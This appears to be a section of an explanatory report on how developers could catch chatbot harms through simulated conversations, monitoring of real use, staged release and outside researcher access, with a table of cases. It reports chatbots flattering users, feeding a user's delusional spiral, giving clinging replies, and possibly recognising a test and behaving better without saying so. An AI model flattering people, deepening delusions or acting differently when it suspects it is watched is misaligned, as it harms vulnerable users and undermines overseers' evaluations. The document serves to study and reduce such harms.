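Developers already accept some delay to reduce other dangers. OpenAI says it started GPT-5.6 with strict safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real use, and it reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted users. It could do the same with features that make a chatbot more intimate, such as an expressive voice or a longer memory.

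Staged release works much less well for open-weight models, because one person with early access can share the model files with everyone, as happened when Stable Diffusion leaked before its public release.

### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders who study private chats depend on figures published by companies or on conversations donated by the few people willing to share them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders must take the published figures at face value. With access to the underlying data, they could check a company's error rates and look for problems the company had not thought to measure. They also need to know when a company changes a model, or they cannot tell whether two studies tested the same version.

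Privacy makes it hard to share conversations. *DelusionEval* includes short excerpts with names and other details removed by hand, but withholds the longer conversations, where some of the worst behaviour appears, because they could not be reliably anonymised. A company could let approved researchers run their own software on its servers and take away only the totals. Researchers could then ask questions the company had not chosen, and nobody would need to publish a transcript.

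### What each method would probably have caught

| Case | Simulated conversations | Monitoring real use | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes from open image models | No | No, once people had downloaded the model | No, because copies spread |
| Undressing with Grok | Unnecessary; a few plain requests would do | Yes | Yes, if staff examined the pictures |
| Fraud with cloned voices | No | In part, by tracing suspicious accounts | In part, by excluding anonymous users |
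| Dependence on Replika | Clinging replies, but not dependence | In part | Only if it lasted months |
| Harm to teenagers on Character.AI | Yes, for sexual role-play | Yes, for sexual role-play and talk of suicide | In part, with adult testers first |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company measured flattery |
| Delusional spirals | Yes, if long enough | Yes | Only if it lasted weeks |

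These judgements assume that the developer was looking for the harm, which is doubtful. Spiral-Bench appeared after newspapers had reported delusional spirals, and *DelusionEval* uses the chats of people who had already been hurt. A simulated user can reveal a known danger in a new model, but somebody must first think of the kind of user to simulate. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish these directed tests from exploratory ones, in which researchers study what people do with a system. Monitoring is the best way to explore. Software could group conversations by subject and report any group that is growing quickly. With such software, staff might have noticed in early 2025 that many people were discussing the hidden nature of the universe with ChatGPT.

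A test could have missed Brooks's spiral by ending too early. ChatGPT's "pierced the veil" remark came 36 messages into the conversation. The ten-turn tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues end before that point, after 20 messages, while a Spiral-Bench conversation runs to 40.

A chatbot may also behave better if it recognises a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot mentioned being tested, but one could have recognised the test without saying so. Replaying real chats reduces this risk because real people wrote the user messages.

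Developers cannot monitor a downloaded model in any of these ways, so monitoring for fake nudes is left to the companies that run model repositories and app stores.
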